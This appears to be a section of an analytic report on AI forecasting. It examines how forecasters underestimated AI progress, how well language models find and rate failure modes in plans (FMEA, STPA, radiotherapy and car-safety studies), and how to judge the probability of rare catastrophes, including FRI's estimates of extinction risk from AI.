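Older samples don't show a clear bias towards caution either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded AI researchers' forecasts of 32 milestones and judged them "just right" overall, but notes that the grading was subjective. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites a 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress.

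Some forecasts of AI progress may never be scored properly. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), FRI asked its panel about near-term progress on a test run by the research organisation METR. The test measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and a model's result is the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the best models had already reached that level. Forecasts are therefore most likely to become hard to score in the areas where AI advances fastest.

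### Whether AI has solved a Millennium problem

In summer 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven math problems since 2000. Astral Codex Ten doesn't give the exact terms of the question, which matter a great deal.

On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down within a finite time (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. On 11 September the Clay Mathematics Institute's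 *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled.

Two complaints followed. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* reports the other complaint, that OpenAI's proof adds a specially designed external force to the fluid, while mathematicians mainly want to know whether a breakdown can happen without one. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed to have proved that it can.

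On the same day, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein ran his own checks and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) noted that the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November.

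The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so if the 5% forecast was about official recognition, the answer for 2026 will be no. If it was about finding a correct proof, the answer is almost certainly yes, and 5% was much too low. The Navier–Stokes proof came from an AI system. Alpöge solved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, so someone could object to crediting that proof to AI, though Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

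FRI's panel answered a stricter question, which required the Clay Institute's recognition but let AI merely "substantially assist". In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives this a 2% chance by 2027, because of the two-year wait, and a 40% chance by 2030. The panel's experts and superforecasters both had medians of about 20% for 2030. Mayland's 2% will probably prove right, but it would have badly misled a planner who took it as a measure of AI's mathematical ability.

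### AI systems' own forecasts

Nearly all of these forecasts came from people. Astral Codex Ten says that AI systems have also underestimated AI progress, but gives no separate figures for them. No one appears to have published a test that scores AI systems only on questions about AI.

Language models could predict AI progress that is too slow or too fast. A model whose training data ends a year before the forecast starts with an outdated idea of what AI can do, unless it finds newer information through search. It may also copy low forecasts that people have published. But some models extended the growth of epidemics much too far, and they might do the same with AI. A good test would have models estimate the probability that AI will pass each of many levels on many measures, then compare the average probability with the share of levels AI passed.

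Researchers at FRI told Astral Codex Ten that a model's AI forecasts don't improve when it is prompted to adopt the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the AI Futures Project, two groups known for expecting fast progress. They said the model gives higher estimates on every AI question without really working out the implications.

Someone who expects AI to do most programming by 2028 should raise her forecasts of AI test scores but lower her forecast of how many junior programmers companies will hire. Her forecast of a treaty to slow AI down could move either way, since governments would have more reason to act but less time. A model that raises all three forecasts has adjusted its numbers without working out the effects of faster progress. FRI's account of this problem is second-hand and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the problem is or whether the newest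 models have it. Users could instead ask conditional questions, such as "If progress is fast, how likely is a treaty?", but AI systems have yet to show that they can answer these well.

### One large miss or many small ones

Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that the wrong forecasts of AI progress need no special explanation, since even good forecasters are sometimes wrong. AI's abilities also tend to improve together, so many wrong forecasts may amount to a single mistake.

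The four results from the 2022 tournament show how much this matters. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities imply that the chance of all four was

0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 = 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000. If a single cause drove them all, the chance of all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, which is 2.3%, or 1 in 43. For the experts, the chance rises from about 1 in 500 to at most 1 in 12. That would be ordinary bad luck for the experts, but still rather unlikely for the superforecasters.

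A standard formula gives the number of independent errors that would be as informative as n correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten misses count as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand count as just under 2. More failed forecasts from the same period therefore add very little evidence. Autumn 2026 is a good example. It included the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of physicists also accepted OpenAI's proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in the 26 years before that.

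Misses from different years are harder to dismiss. The experts who forecast 14% on the programming test in late 2025 already knew about the Olympiad gold medals, so they could have adjusted. AI researchers' forecasts in surveys also keep moving toward earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. If forecasters can predict the direction of their next revision, they should revise now. However, Sarma and colleagues also warn that the wording of such questions can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

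If the record reflects one large miss, future forecasts should be too high about as often as too low. The reversion to the mean that some experts expect should only bring the errors back towards zero, because a run of surprises in one direction doesn't make a run in the other direction more likely.

### Base rates against trends in computing power

Forecasters are usually advised to start from a base rate and adjust it slightly. Mayland estimated that the Millennium problems were about 100 years old on average, and mathematicians had solved one of the seven. One solution in roughly 700 problem-years implies a chance of under 1% a year of solving one of the other six. His forecast was much higher, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from a solution. Hassabis was about right on the timing, but a rival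 found a solution first.

Another way to forecast AI is to extend the trends that drive it, especially the growth of computing power. Models improve fairly regularly as developers train them with more computing power and data, a pattern known as scaling laws. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the 2022 tournament's forecasts of these trends with estimates by the research group Epoch. Superforecasters expected spending on training to grow by 6–11% a year, while Epoch's range was 34–91%. Over eight years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 2.3, 34% by 10, and 91% by about 180. Someone who expects spending to grow as slowly as the superforecasters did will underestimate AI's progress even if she understands the technology well.

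Extending trends can also produce inaccurate forecasts. FRI's straight-line projection put parity on ForecastBench about ten months too late. Many people in the 2025 survey assumed that AI companies' revenue would keep growing two- or threefold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it grew 4.8-fold. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. FRI attributes this partly to questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, so the result is weak evidence about forecasting AI in particular.

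Forecasting from base rates and extending growth trends are more similar than they sound, since a growth trend is itself a kind of base rate. Forecasters disagree about whether to rely on the history of unsolved problems or the recent history of AI. If cautious forecasters underestimated progress because they relied on the wrong history, they will keep doing so for as long as investment in computing grows quickly. When that growth slows, the forecasters who extend trends will be wrong.

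### Test scores and practical effects

Forecasters may also have been wrong about test scores without being very wrong about what AI changes in practice. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians were learning little from the proof. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive at the rate optimists predict but useful at the slower rate sceptics predict. The survey's revenue figures are evidence against this view, because customers paid far more for AI than even enthusiasts had expected.

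On this view, test scores should keep exceeding forecasts, but measures of use should not. FRI's question about driverless cars will help test this. Driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024, and the panel's median expert expects 7.3% in 2027. Mayland expects 2.2% because he thinks factories and regulators will slow their rollout.

### Plans that depend on the speed of AI

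Suppose a government is considering a £20 million laboratory to test AI models for a dangerous ability. The laboratory takes three years to build, and being without it when the ability arrives would cost £100 million. The choice depends on whether the chance of arrival within three years is above 20%. If the forecast is 10%, the government would wait, which is a mistake if such forecasts tend to be too low and the true chance is 25%.

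The government can't determine from the record how much to raise the forecast probability. Most of the famous misses are events that happened, and a correction would also require knowing how many events with similar forecasts did not happen. The government can still check whether it would make the same choice if the probability were two or three times as high. If not, it could spend a little now on staff and a site so that it could finish the laboratory quickly later.

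Planning for fast progress carries its own risks. A campaign for regulation that relied on the level of public concern that was forecast for 2025 would have found less than a third of that level. A safety funder who spends everything by 2028 will have nothing left if dangerous systems arrive in 2035.

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observations should prompt a change of plan. They suggest, for example, that planners drop the assumption of slow progress once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or once they carry out more than half of AI research. They also advise basing each policy on its own evidence, so that safety measures depend on what AI can do and job programmes depend on what happens in the labour market.

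Plans that trigger action when AI reaches a given capability need measurements that arrive in time. If a government waited for the Clay Institute to recognise a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, it would act at least two years after the solution was published. If it waited for METR's test to show that a model can handle month-long tasks, it could wait indefinitely unless METR writes longer tasks.

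## Finding the ways a plan can fail

Forecasting contests supply the questions, but planners have to come up with their own, and nobody can estimate the chance of a failure that no one has thought of. If a hospital's managers never consider whether a flood could disable the backup generator, they won't ask for a forecast of that risk, however good their forecasters are.

### Failure tables and premortems

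Engineers have a standard method for this, called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team goes through a system step by step, lists the ways in which each part could fail, and records the causes and effects. The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for likelihood, severity and how hard it would be to notice in time, and multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first. These entries for a hospital's backup power are invented:

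| Failure | Cause | Effect | Likelihood | Severity | Hard to notice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator doesn't start | Flat starter battery | Ventilators run on batteries for minutes | 3 | 10 | 3 | 90 |
| Generator stops after six hours | Flood blocks the fuel delivery | Intensive care loses power | 2 | 10 | 7 | 140 |
| Operating theatre gets no backup power | Wiring error during renovation | Lights fail during surgery | 2 | 9 | 9 | 162 |
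| Tank is half empty | Nobody refilled it after a test | Generator runs for half as long | 5 | 6 | 2 | 60 |

The wiring error comes first, although it is unlikely, because nobody would notice it until the power failed.

Multiplying the scores can mislead, because a severity of 10 isn't twice as bad as a 5. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) applied the method to lung cancer radiotherapy at a British hospital. Coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily, which enlarges the treated area, had the highest product at 400, while treating the wrong patient had only 40.

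A premortem is less formal. Team members imagine that their plan has already failed badly, and each writes down why. Because a premortem doesn't start from a list of parts, it can bring up failures that a table misses. For example, the only technician who could connect the generator by hand may have retired. Most of the research on using language models to find possible failures concerns FMEA and related engineering methods.

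### How many failures language models find

Models find most visible hazards. In *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (2026), researchers placed 19 hazards, such as an unsecured gas cylinder, in a test environment, and GPT-4o identified 18 of them from images. It also made four false reports, two of hazards that didn't exist and two that mislabelled real hazards. Finding the ways a plan can fail is harder, because the failures haven't happened yet and there are no images of them.

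Models may also stop looking too soon. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on computer code with known security flaws. One model found 91% of the flaws in files with a single flaw but only 39% in files with nine. The models tested are now old, but a planner can still guard against the problem by asking about each part of a plan separately.

In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) looked for new ways that an automated radiotherapy planning system could fail. Physicists, engineers and software developers who knew the system prompted four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and got 190 candidate failures. They rejected 44 (23%) as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 (35%) as duplicates. The other 79 were missing from earlier analyses by human experts, one of which had listed 290 failures. Three of the 79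 counted as high risk, all concerning responsibility. In the worst, staff skip a manual check because they assume the software has done it.

That is a useful result, but the study had no comparison group, and a fresh team of people might have found new failures too. The worst failure also closely resembles one on an earlier list, but the team counted it as new because its cause was different. Because the team left out already known failures, the results don't show what share of the 290 the models would have found.

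Another approach is to make the model consider every case. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding unsafe commands, since accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. For each command, the analyst considers what would happen if it were missing, unwanted, badly timed, or too long or short. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a blank entry for each of these cases, which a language model must fill in or mark as not applicable. With models from five companies, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. The model can't skip a case, but the analysis still depends on the model's list of who gives commands. If that list omits the porter who refuels the generator, the analysis won't cover a failure to refuel it.

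Models did worse without that structure. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, failed to consider the system as a whole or to follow up their own earlier answers. The first experiments also had mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023), ChatGPT answered questions about three versions of a simple system. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that 64% of those answers contained something useful. It also cites a study in which about half of the unsafe commands ChatGPT-4 listed needed correction, and another in which only 19–37% of four models' scenarios for industrial plants made sense.

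### Rating the failures

A planner with a list of 79 failures needs to know which ones matter. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine recent models with car safety engineers on situations in which a car accelerates by itself. The models described the accident and the people at risk, then rated how common the situation is, how severe the harm would be, and how easily someone could prevent it. A fixed table in the industry's standard converts these ratings into a safety level, from "no special measures" up to the strictest requirements.

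Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible descriptions but rate risks badly. In rating the safety level, the best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. A simple rule based on details such as speed and road type scored 0.171, which beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When prompted to reason step by step, the models missed more dangers. Among cases that needed special measures, the share they rated as needing none rose from 15% to 41%.

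The conclusion about descriptions looks too generous. Most models scored above 0.9 for identifying the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for describing how the accident would unfold. The answer key may explain part of those low scores. In one example, the engineers' answer puts the car on a downhill road, but the scenario printed in the paper doesn't mention a slope.

The models used by Nair and colleagues erred in the other direction. They gave the 79 new failures an average severity of 7.3, against the experts' 4.1, and the average product of their scores was three times as high. A planner therefore can't correct a model's ratings by always raising or always lowering them. Experts are an imperfect standard too, since members of Gilmore and Rowbottom's team of seven differed by more than five points on at least one score for half of the failures on the first list.

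### The cost of checking a long list

Language models write these lists quickly. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report about 200 rows in 20 minutes for an industrial process. If an engineer needs ten minutes to check each row, checking them all will take about 33 hours. Gilmore and Rowbottom's team spent 29.5 hours of staff time on its whole analysis. The two systems are very different, but the comparison suggests that using a model could save much less time than the 20-minute figure implies.

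Siddique worries that engineers who start from an AI's list will check its entries instead of looking for what it missed. The suggested remedy is for people and the AI to make separate lists and then combine them. Suppose the people would find 60% of the failures and the AI 50%. If their omissions are unrelated, the combined list contains

1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%

If the AI finds only failures that the people also found, the combined list still contains 60% of the failures. Siddique relies on a mathematical model and on experiments in other fields, so the size of the effect in safety work is unknown. But writing a list before reading the AI's takes little effort, and the same advice applies to a premortem.

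### Writing questions and scenarios

Forecasting companies also want AI systems to choose which questions to ask. Mantic's Toby Shevlane says in The Straits Times that the most advanced models can write their own questions about the future and estimate the probabilities. He sells such a system, and the article gives no evidence of how good the questions are. In Good Judgment's trials, AI systems were bad at writing questions. A fair test would have people judge whether the answer to each question could change a decision, without knowing who wrote it.

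*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to handle disasters that have never happened. The paper is about harm from advanced AI, but the idea comes from American terrorism insurance, where a government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from imagined attacks. One exercise described a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

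Their procedure gives the storytelling and the estimating to different groups:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what and in what order.
2. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for disasters that have actually happened.
4. The agency combines both sets of estimates.
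5. It publishes the story and the new estimate of the total risk.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

In the underlying model, the expected yearly loss from a type of disaster is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. An event that underwriters expect once in 200 years at a cost of £40 million adds £200,000 a year to the estimate. If an analyst who relies on past disasters has a 25% chance of thinking of the event, her estimate will be £150,000 too low on average.

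Carpenter and colleagues claim that this process gives a more complete estimate of risk than history alone. They also expect underwriters to judge a frightening story more sceptically if they didn't write it themselves. The stories should include points at which someone could have prevented the disaster, so that they suggest precautions as well as losses.

The proposal is theoretical, and Carpenter and colleagues think trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useful. The mathematics measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' own figure, so it doesn't show that the estimates would be accurate. If the underwriters had wrongly expected the event once in 20 years, her apparent error would rise to £1.5 million. Carpenter and colleagues consider exaggerated fears, but the improvement depends on underwriters making smaller errors as the imagined disaster gets worse.

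The insurance exercise also covers only half of the procedure, because the insurers mainly estimate losses, not probabilities. The chance of a bomb at one particular street corner at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday is almost zero, so the underwriters must estimate the chance of a whole class of similar attacks. They may disagree about which attacks belong in that class.

It still seems sensible to separate writing stories of failure from estimating their probabilities, because added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. A planner could easily try this by using a different language model for each job, though both models may overlook the same problems.

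### Whether good forecasters find more failures

Listing the ways a plan can fail takes some of the same knowledge as forecasting. Someone who knows what usually stops generators from starting can list those causes and give each a sensible probability.

However, a forecaster can score well by expecting things to stay as they are, and overlooking a possible failure doesn't lower its score if no question covers that failure. Suppose a plan has ten independent weak points, each with a 3% chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. A system that identifies only three of them, and gives each exactly 3%, puts the chance at 9%. Its three estimates are correct, but its total is far too low because it missed the other seven weak points. A contest could penalise the omission by including a question on whether the plan will fail at all, but the planner would still not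 know which other weak points to fix.

Wu and colleagues' results show that a model can become more accurate overall while getting worse at recognizing unusual cases. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned the right safety level in 36% of cases, up from 25%, but its score on the measure that weights all levels equally fell from 0.208 to 0.187.

A single model can also be good at listing what could go wrong but bad at forecasting what will happen. The model that mentioned a currency reform and then forecast continued hyperinflation would have done well at the first task.

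Tests on past accidents don't establish whether models can find the ways a plan can fail. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, gave four models reports of 19 radiotherapy incidents and asked for the root causes. This tests causal knowledge, but the model doesn't have to identify the failure because the report describes it.

### A test with sealed lists

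A direct test would compare lists of possible failures written in advance with the failures that followed. Gilmore and Rowbottom ran a similar test with their human team, comparing the 36 failures it listed with two years of incident reports. The list covered 25 of the 38 incidents, and nine of the 13 it missed were delays or problems with appointment times. But these were past incidents, so the team may have remembered some of them.

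In a better study, ten similar hospital departments could each give the same information to a team of experts and to twenty AI systems with different forecasting records. Every team and system would list up to 40 failures that could happen in the next two years, with a probability for each. The limit matters because a longer list will include more of the failures that occur, even if most of it is padding. An independent group would seal the lists and later match them to the incidents without knowing who had written them. People should check the matching, because Tetteh and colleagues found that an early automatic comparison showed total disagreement between models that had used different names for the same thing.

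The main result would be the share of incidents that appeared on each list, with serious incidents counting for more. Researchers could then check whether the systems with the best forecasting records had also written the best lists. More capable models will probably do better at both, so researchers should compare systems of similar general ability.

One department would not have enough incidents to show reliably which list is better. If one list catches 10 percentage points more incidents than another, and the two differ on 30% of incidents, the standard error of the difference with 38 incidents is about 9 points, so the better list could easily look no better than the other. With 380 incidents from ten departments, the standard error is about 3 points, though it would be somewhat larger if incidents within a department are related.

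A hospital can't ethically leave an urgent warning sealed. A reviewer could pass such warnings on and exclude those failures from every list's score, but this would remove some of the most valuable entries. Incident records are also incomplete because staff don't report everything, as *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* notes. A failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year in each department would have only a 2% chance of happening anywhere during the study. The results would therefore mostly concern common failures, and a list that included a rare disaster would usually score no better than one that left it out.

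## Judging that a catastrophe is improbable

Suppose a company building a chemical plant asks an AI system how likely a major explosion is, and the system estimates a 0.1% chance over the plant's lifetime. An explosion would cost $10 billion, and a safeguard that prevents it costs $50 million, so the company should buy the safeguard if the chance is above 0.5%. At 0.1%, the expected loss is only $10 million, so the company doesn't buy it. But if the true chance is 1%, the expected loss is $100 million, and skipping the safeguard leaves the company $50 million worse off on average.

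A company may trust a language model because it forecasts elections and interest rates well, but that record provides almost no evidence about whether the model underestimates the probability of a catastrophe.

### Errors that contests hardly register

Confusing a probability of 1% with one of 0.1% adds (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081, to the expected Brier score. In January 2026, superforecasters led the best AI systems on ForecastBench by 0.017, about 200 times as much. A system could therefore make this tenfold error on every rare event and still tie with the superforecasters.

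The log score is more sensitive to this error. Forecasting 0.1% when the true chance is 1% carries an expected penalty of 0.014, about the same as forecasting 42% when the true chance is 50%. Under the Brier score, the penalty for the 42% forecast is about 80 times that for the tenfold error. The log score also penalizes this underestimate more than the reverse error. Forecasting 1% when the true chance is 0.1% carries an expected log penalty of only 0.0067, while the Brier penalty is 0.000081 in both cases.

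Even so, the log score heavily penalizes a forecast that was too low only when the disaster happens. A system that forecast 0.1% gains 0.009 points on one that forecast 1% each time nothing happens, and loses 2.3 points to it each time the disaster happens. If the true chance is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 such questions will pass without a disaster, leaving the system that forecast 0.1% ahead even though its forecasts were worse.

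Ruling out even a fairly large risk takes a long safe record. If each plant had a 1% chance of exploding during its life, the chance that 300 independent plants would all avoid an explosion is just under 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so a record that long makes a 1% risk hard to believe. Ruling out a 0.1% risk takes about 3,000 plants, and ruling out a one-in-a-million risk takes about 3 million. Plants that share a design or a flood plain provide less evidence, since one cause could destroy several of them.

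If a system's forecasts are capped so that they never fall below 3%, they always imply an expected loss of at least $300 million from the explosion, and the company would buy the safeguard however safe the plant was. The company should read a forecast of 3% as "3% or less", but that doesn't help when the threshold is 0.5%. The cap barely worsens the system's score in a contest. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecast of 3% adds only 0.0008 to the expected Brier score.

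In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can measure skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One reports them exactly, and the other reports any probability below 1% as 1%. Each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

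Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between the questions affect their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their forecasts would differ only where the true probability was below 1%. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of them would concern rare events. A test made up entirely of rare events could detect the cap with about 1,000 questions, which an AI company could afford at a few dollars a forecast.

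### Looking for tests on rare events

No one appears to have published such a test of language models on real events. Ordinary calibration checks are a poor substitute. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) cites a demonstration that forecasts can pass the usual checks and still be unreliable for extreme events. For example, suppose 10,000 forecasts between 0 and 10% average 5%, so about 500 of the events should happen. If 1,000 of those forecasts are 0.1% and should have been 1%, about nine extra events will happen, too few to notice among 500.

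*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested the tails of forecasts from time-series models, which are not language models. The models that were overconfident overall were even more overconfident at the 10th and 90th percentiles. The paper leaves the one-in-a-thousand level, where a disaster forecast would fall, to future work.

A first test of language models could use questions about rare events with many recorded outcomes, such as whether a named company will go bankrupt this month. If a system gave 0.1% to each of 10,000 such events, about ten should happen. If a hundred did, the system would be underestimating rare events by a factor of ten. The organisers would have to spread the questions over several years, because one financial crisis could bankrupt dozens of companies at once. A good result would support the system's 0.1% forecast for another bankruptcy more strongly than a 0.1% forecast for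 a disaster with no records to learn from.

Another approach is to break a rare event into steps that are common enough to check. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does something similar to estimate how often a model will produce a particular harmful output, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. It also introduces scoring rules for very small probabilities. For the plant, an engineer might estimate a 10% chance of a serious leak, a 5% chance that the alarm then fails, and a 20% chance that the gas ignites. The product is 0.1%, and the company can compare each estimate with maintenance records. But if a power cut could both cause the leak and disable the alarm, the true chance may be several times higher.

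### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this possibility often matters more than the calculated risk. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the overall chance is

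P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total probability of a catastrophe is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

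One in a thousand is a reasonable or even optimistic guess for the rate of serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. The underlying theory can also be wrong, or someone can misapply it. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one type of lithium.

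Their main example is particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the chance of a collider at Brookhaven in New York turning the planet into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong. It did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth and stars having survived natural collisions, and people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Nobody corrected this until the collider had been running for five years.

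The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom redid the calculation without that flaw and got a lower risk, less than one in a trillion. So a bad argument for safety doesn't necessarily mean danger, and the overall risk depends heavily on P(X | not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate. Still, some published claims are far stronger than any argument can support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who studied whether the Large Hadron Collider could produce a dangerous black hole, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

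A flaw in the case for a 40% risk could as easily mean that the risk is lower as that it is higher, but when the claimed risk is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. Ord and colleagues deny that their argument would rule out every action, even though nobody can prove that so much as dropping a pencil is safe. Without a plausible mechanism, they reply, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the argument to themselves and find that even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the overall estimate is still about one in ten million.

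For an AI's verdict, the fallback is whatever the planner would have believed without it, which is usually a base rate. Suppose the system puts the explosion at one in a million, there is a 2% chance that it has misread a document or missed a shared cause, and one in 1,000 similar plants explode. The company should then work with

0.98 × 0.000001 + 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.000021

or about one in 48,000. That is still far below the 0.5% at which the safeguard becomes worthwhile, so the verdict is good enough for this decision. If 2% of similar plants exploded, the system's reasoning could be wrong up to a quarter of the time before the company should change its mind. But for a decision with a threshold of one in a million, as with a risk to all of humanity, the reasoning could be wrong only once in 20,000 times. No forecasting record comes close to showing that an AI system is so reliable.

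A judgment that a catastrophe is improbable is much more reliable when independent arguments support it. If two systems each have a 2% chance of a serious flaw and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.04%. Asking one model five times helps much less, because it may repeat the same mistake.

### Human forecasts of extinction

The largest attempt to get careful human estimates of such risks is FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest whose participants underestimated AI progress. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast alone, then in teams, and wrote out their reasons to try to persuade one another. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and its later account of the AI questions give these medians for 2100:

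| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (over 10% of people die within five years) | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Few participants changed their minds, despite months of discussion and cash prizes for persuading others. Disagreement about how soon advanced AI will arrive didn't explain most of the gap either. When FRI asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate therefore fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. These figures cover only the people who answered a later survey.

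Nobody could score these forecasts for decades, so FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI. That would favour the low estimates if people who are good at predicting others' opinions are also good at predicting events. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, not experts, and FRI notes that this may be because they are a small group who often talk to one another.

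Once 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on them with their views on long-term risks. The correlations were close to zero, and none were significant, so the results don't favour either the worried or the unworried participants. The test was weak, because 38 questions are too few to distinguish well between good forecasters, and the participants were all fairly close in skill. A correlation near zero also doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant. If the true risk were in the middle of the range of estimates, the best forecasters would cluster around the middle, and the correlation would be zero even though their estimates were better.

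The wording of a question may affect estimates more than the forecaster's skill does, at least among the public. A commenter on FRI's announcement noted that when FRI asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and that he expected a smaller one among experts and superforecasters. A user can easily check an AI system for the same weakness by asking for the risk both as a percentage and as odds.

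In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked its standing panel about AI catastrophes. According to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of AI killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and at 10% if it progresses fast. These are conditional forecasts, so a government can't infer from them how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk.

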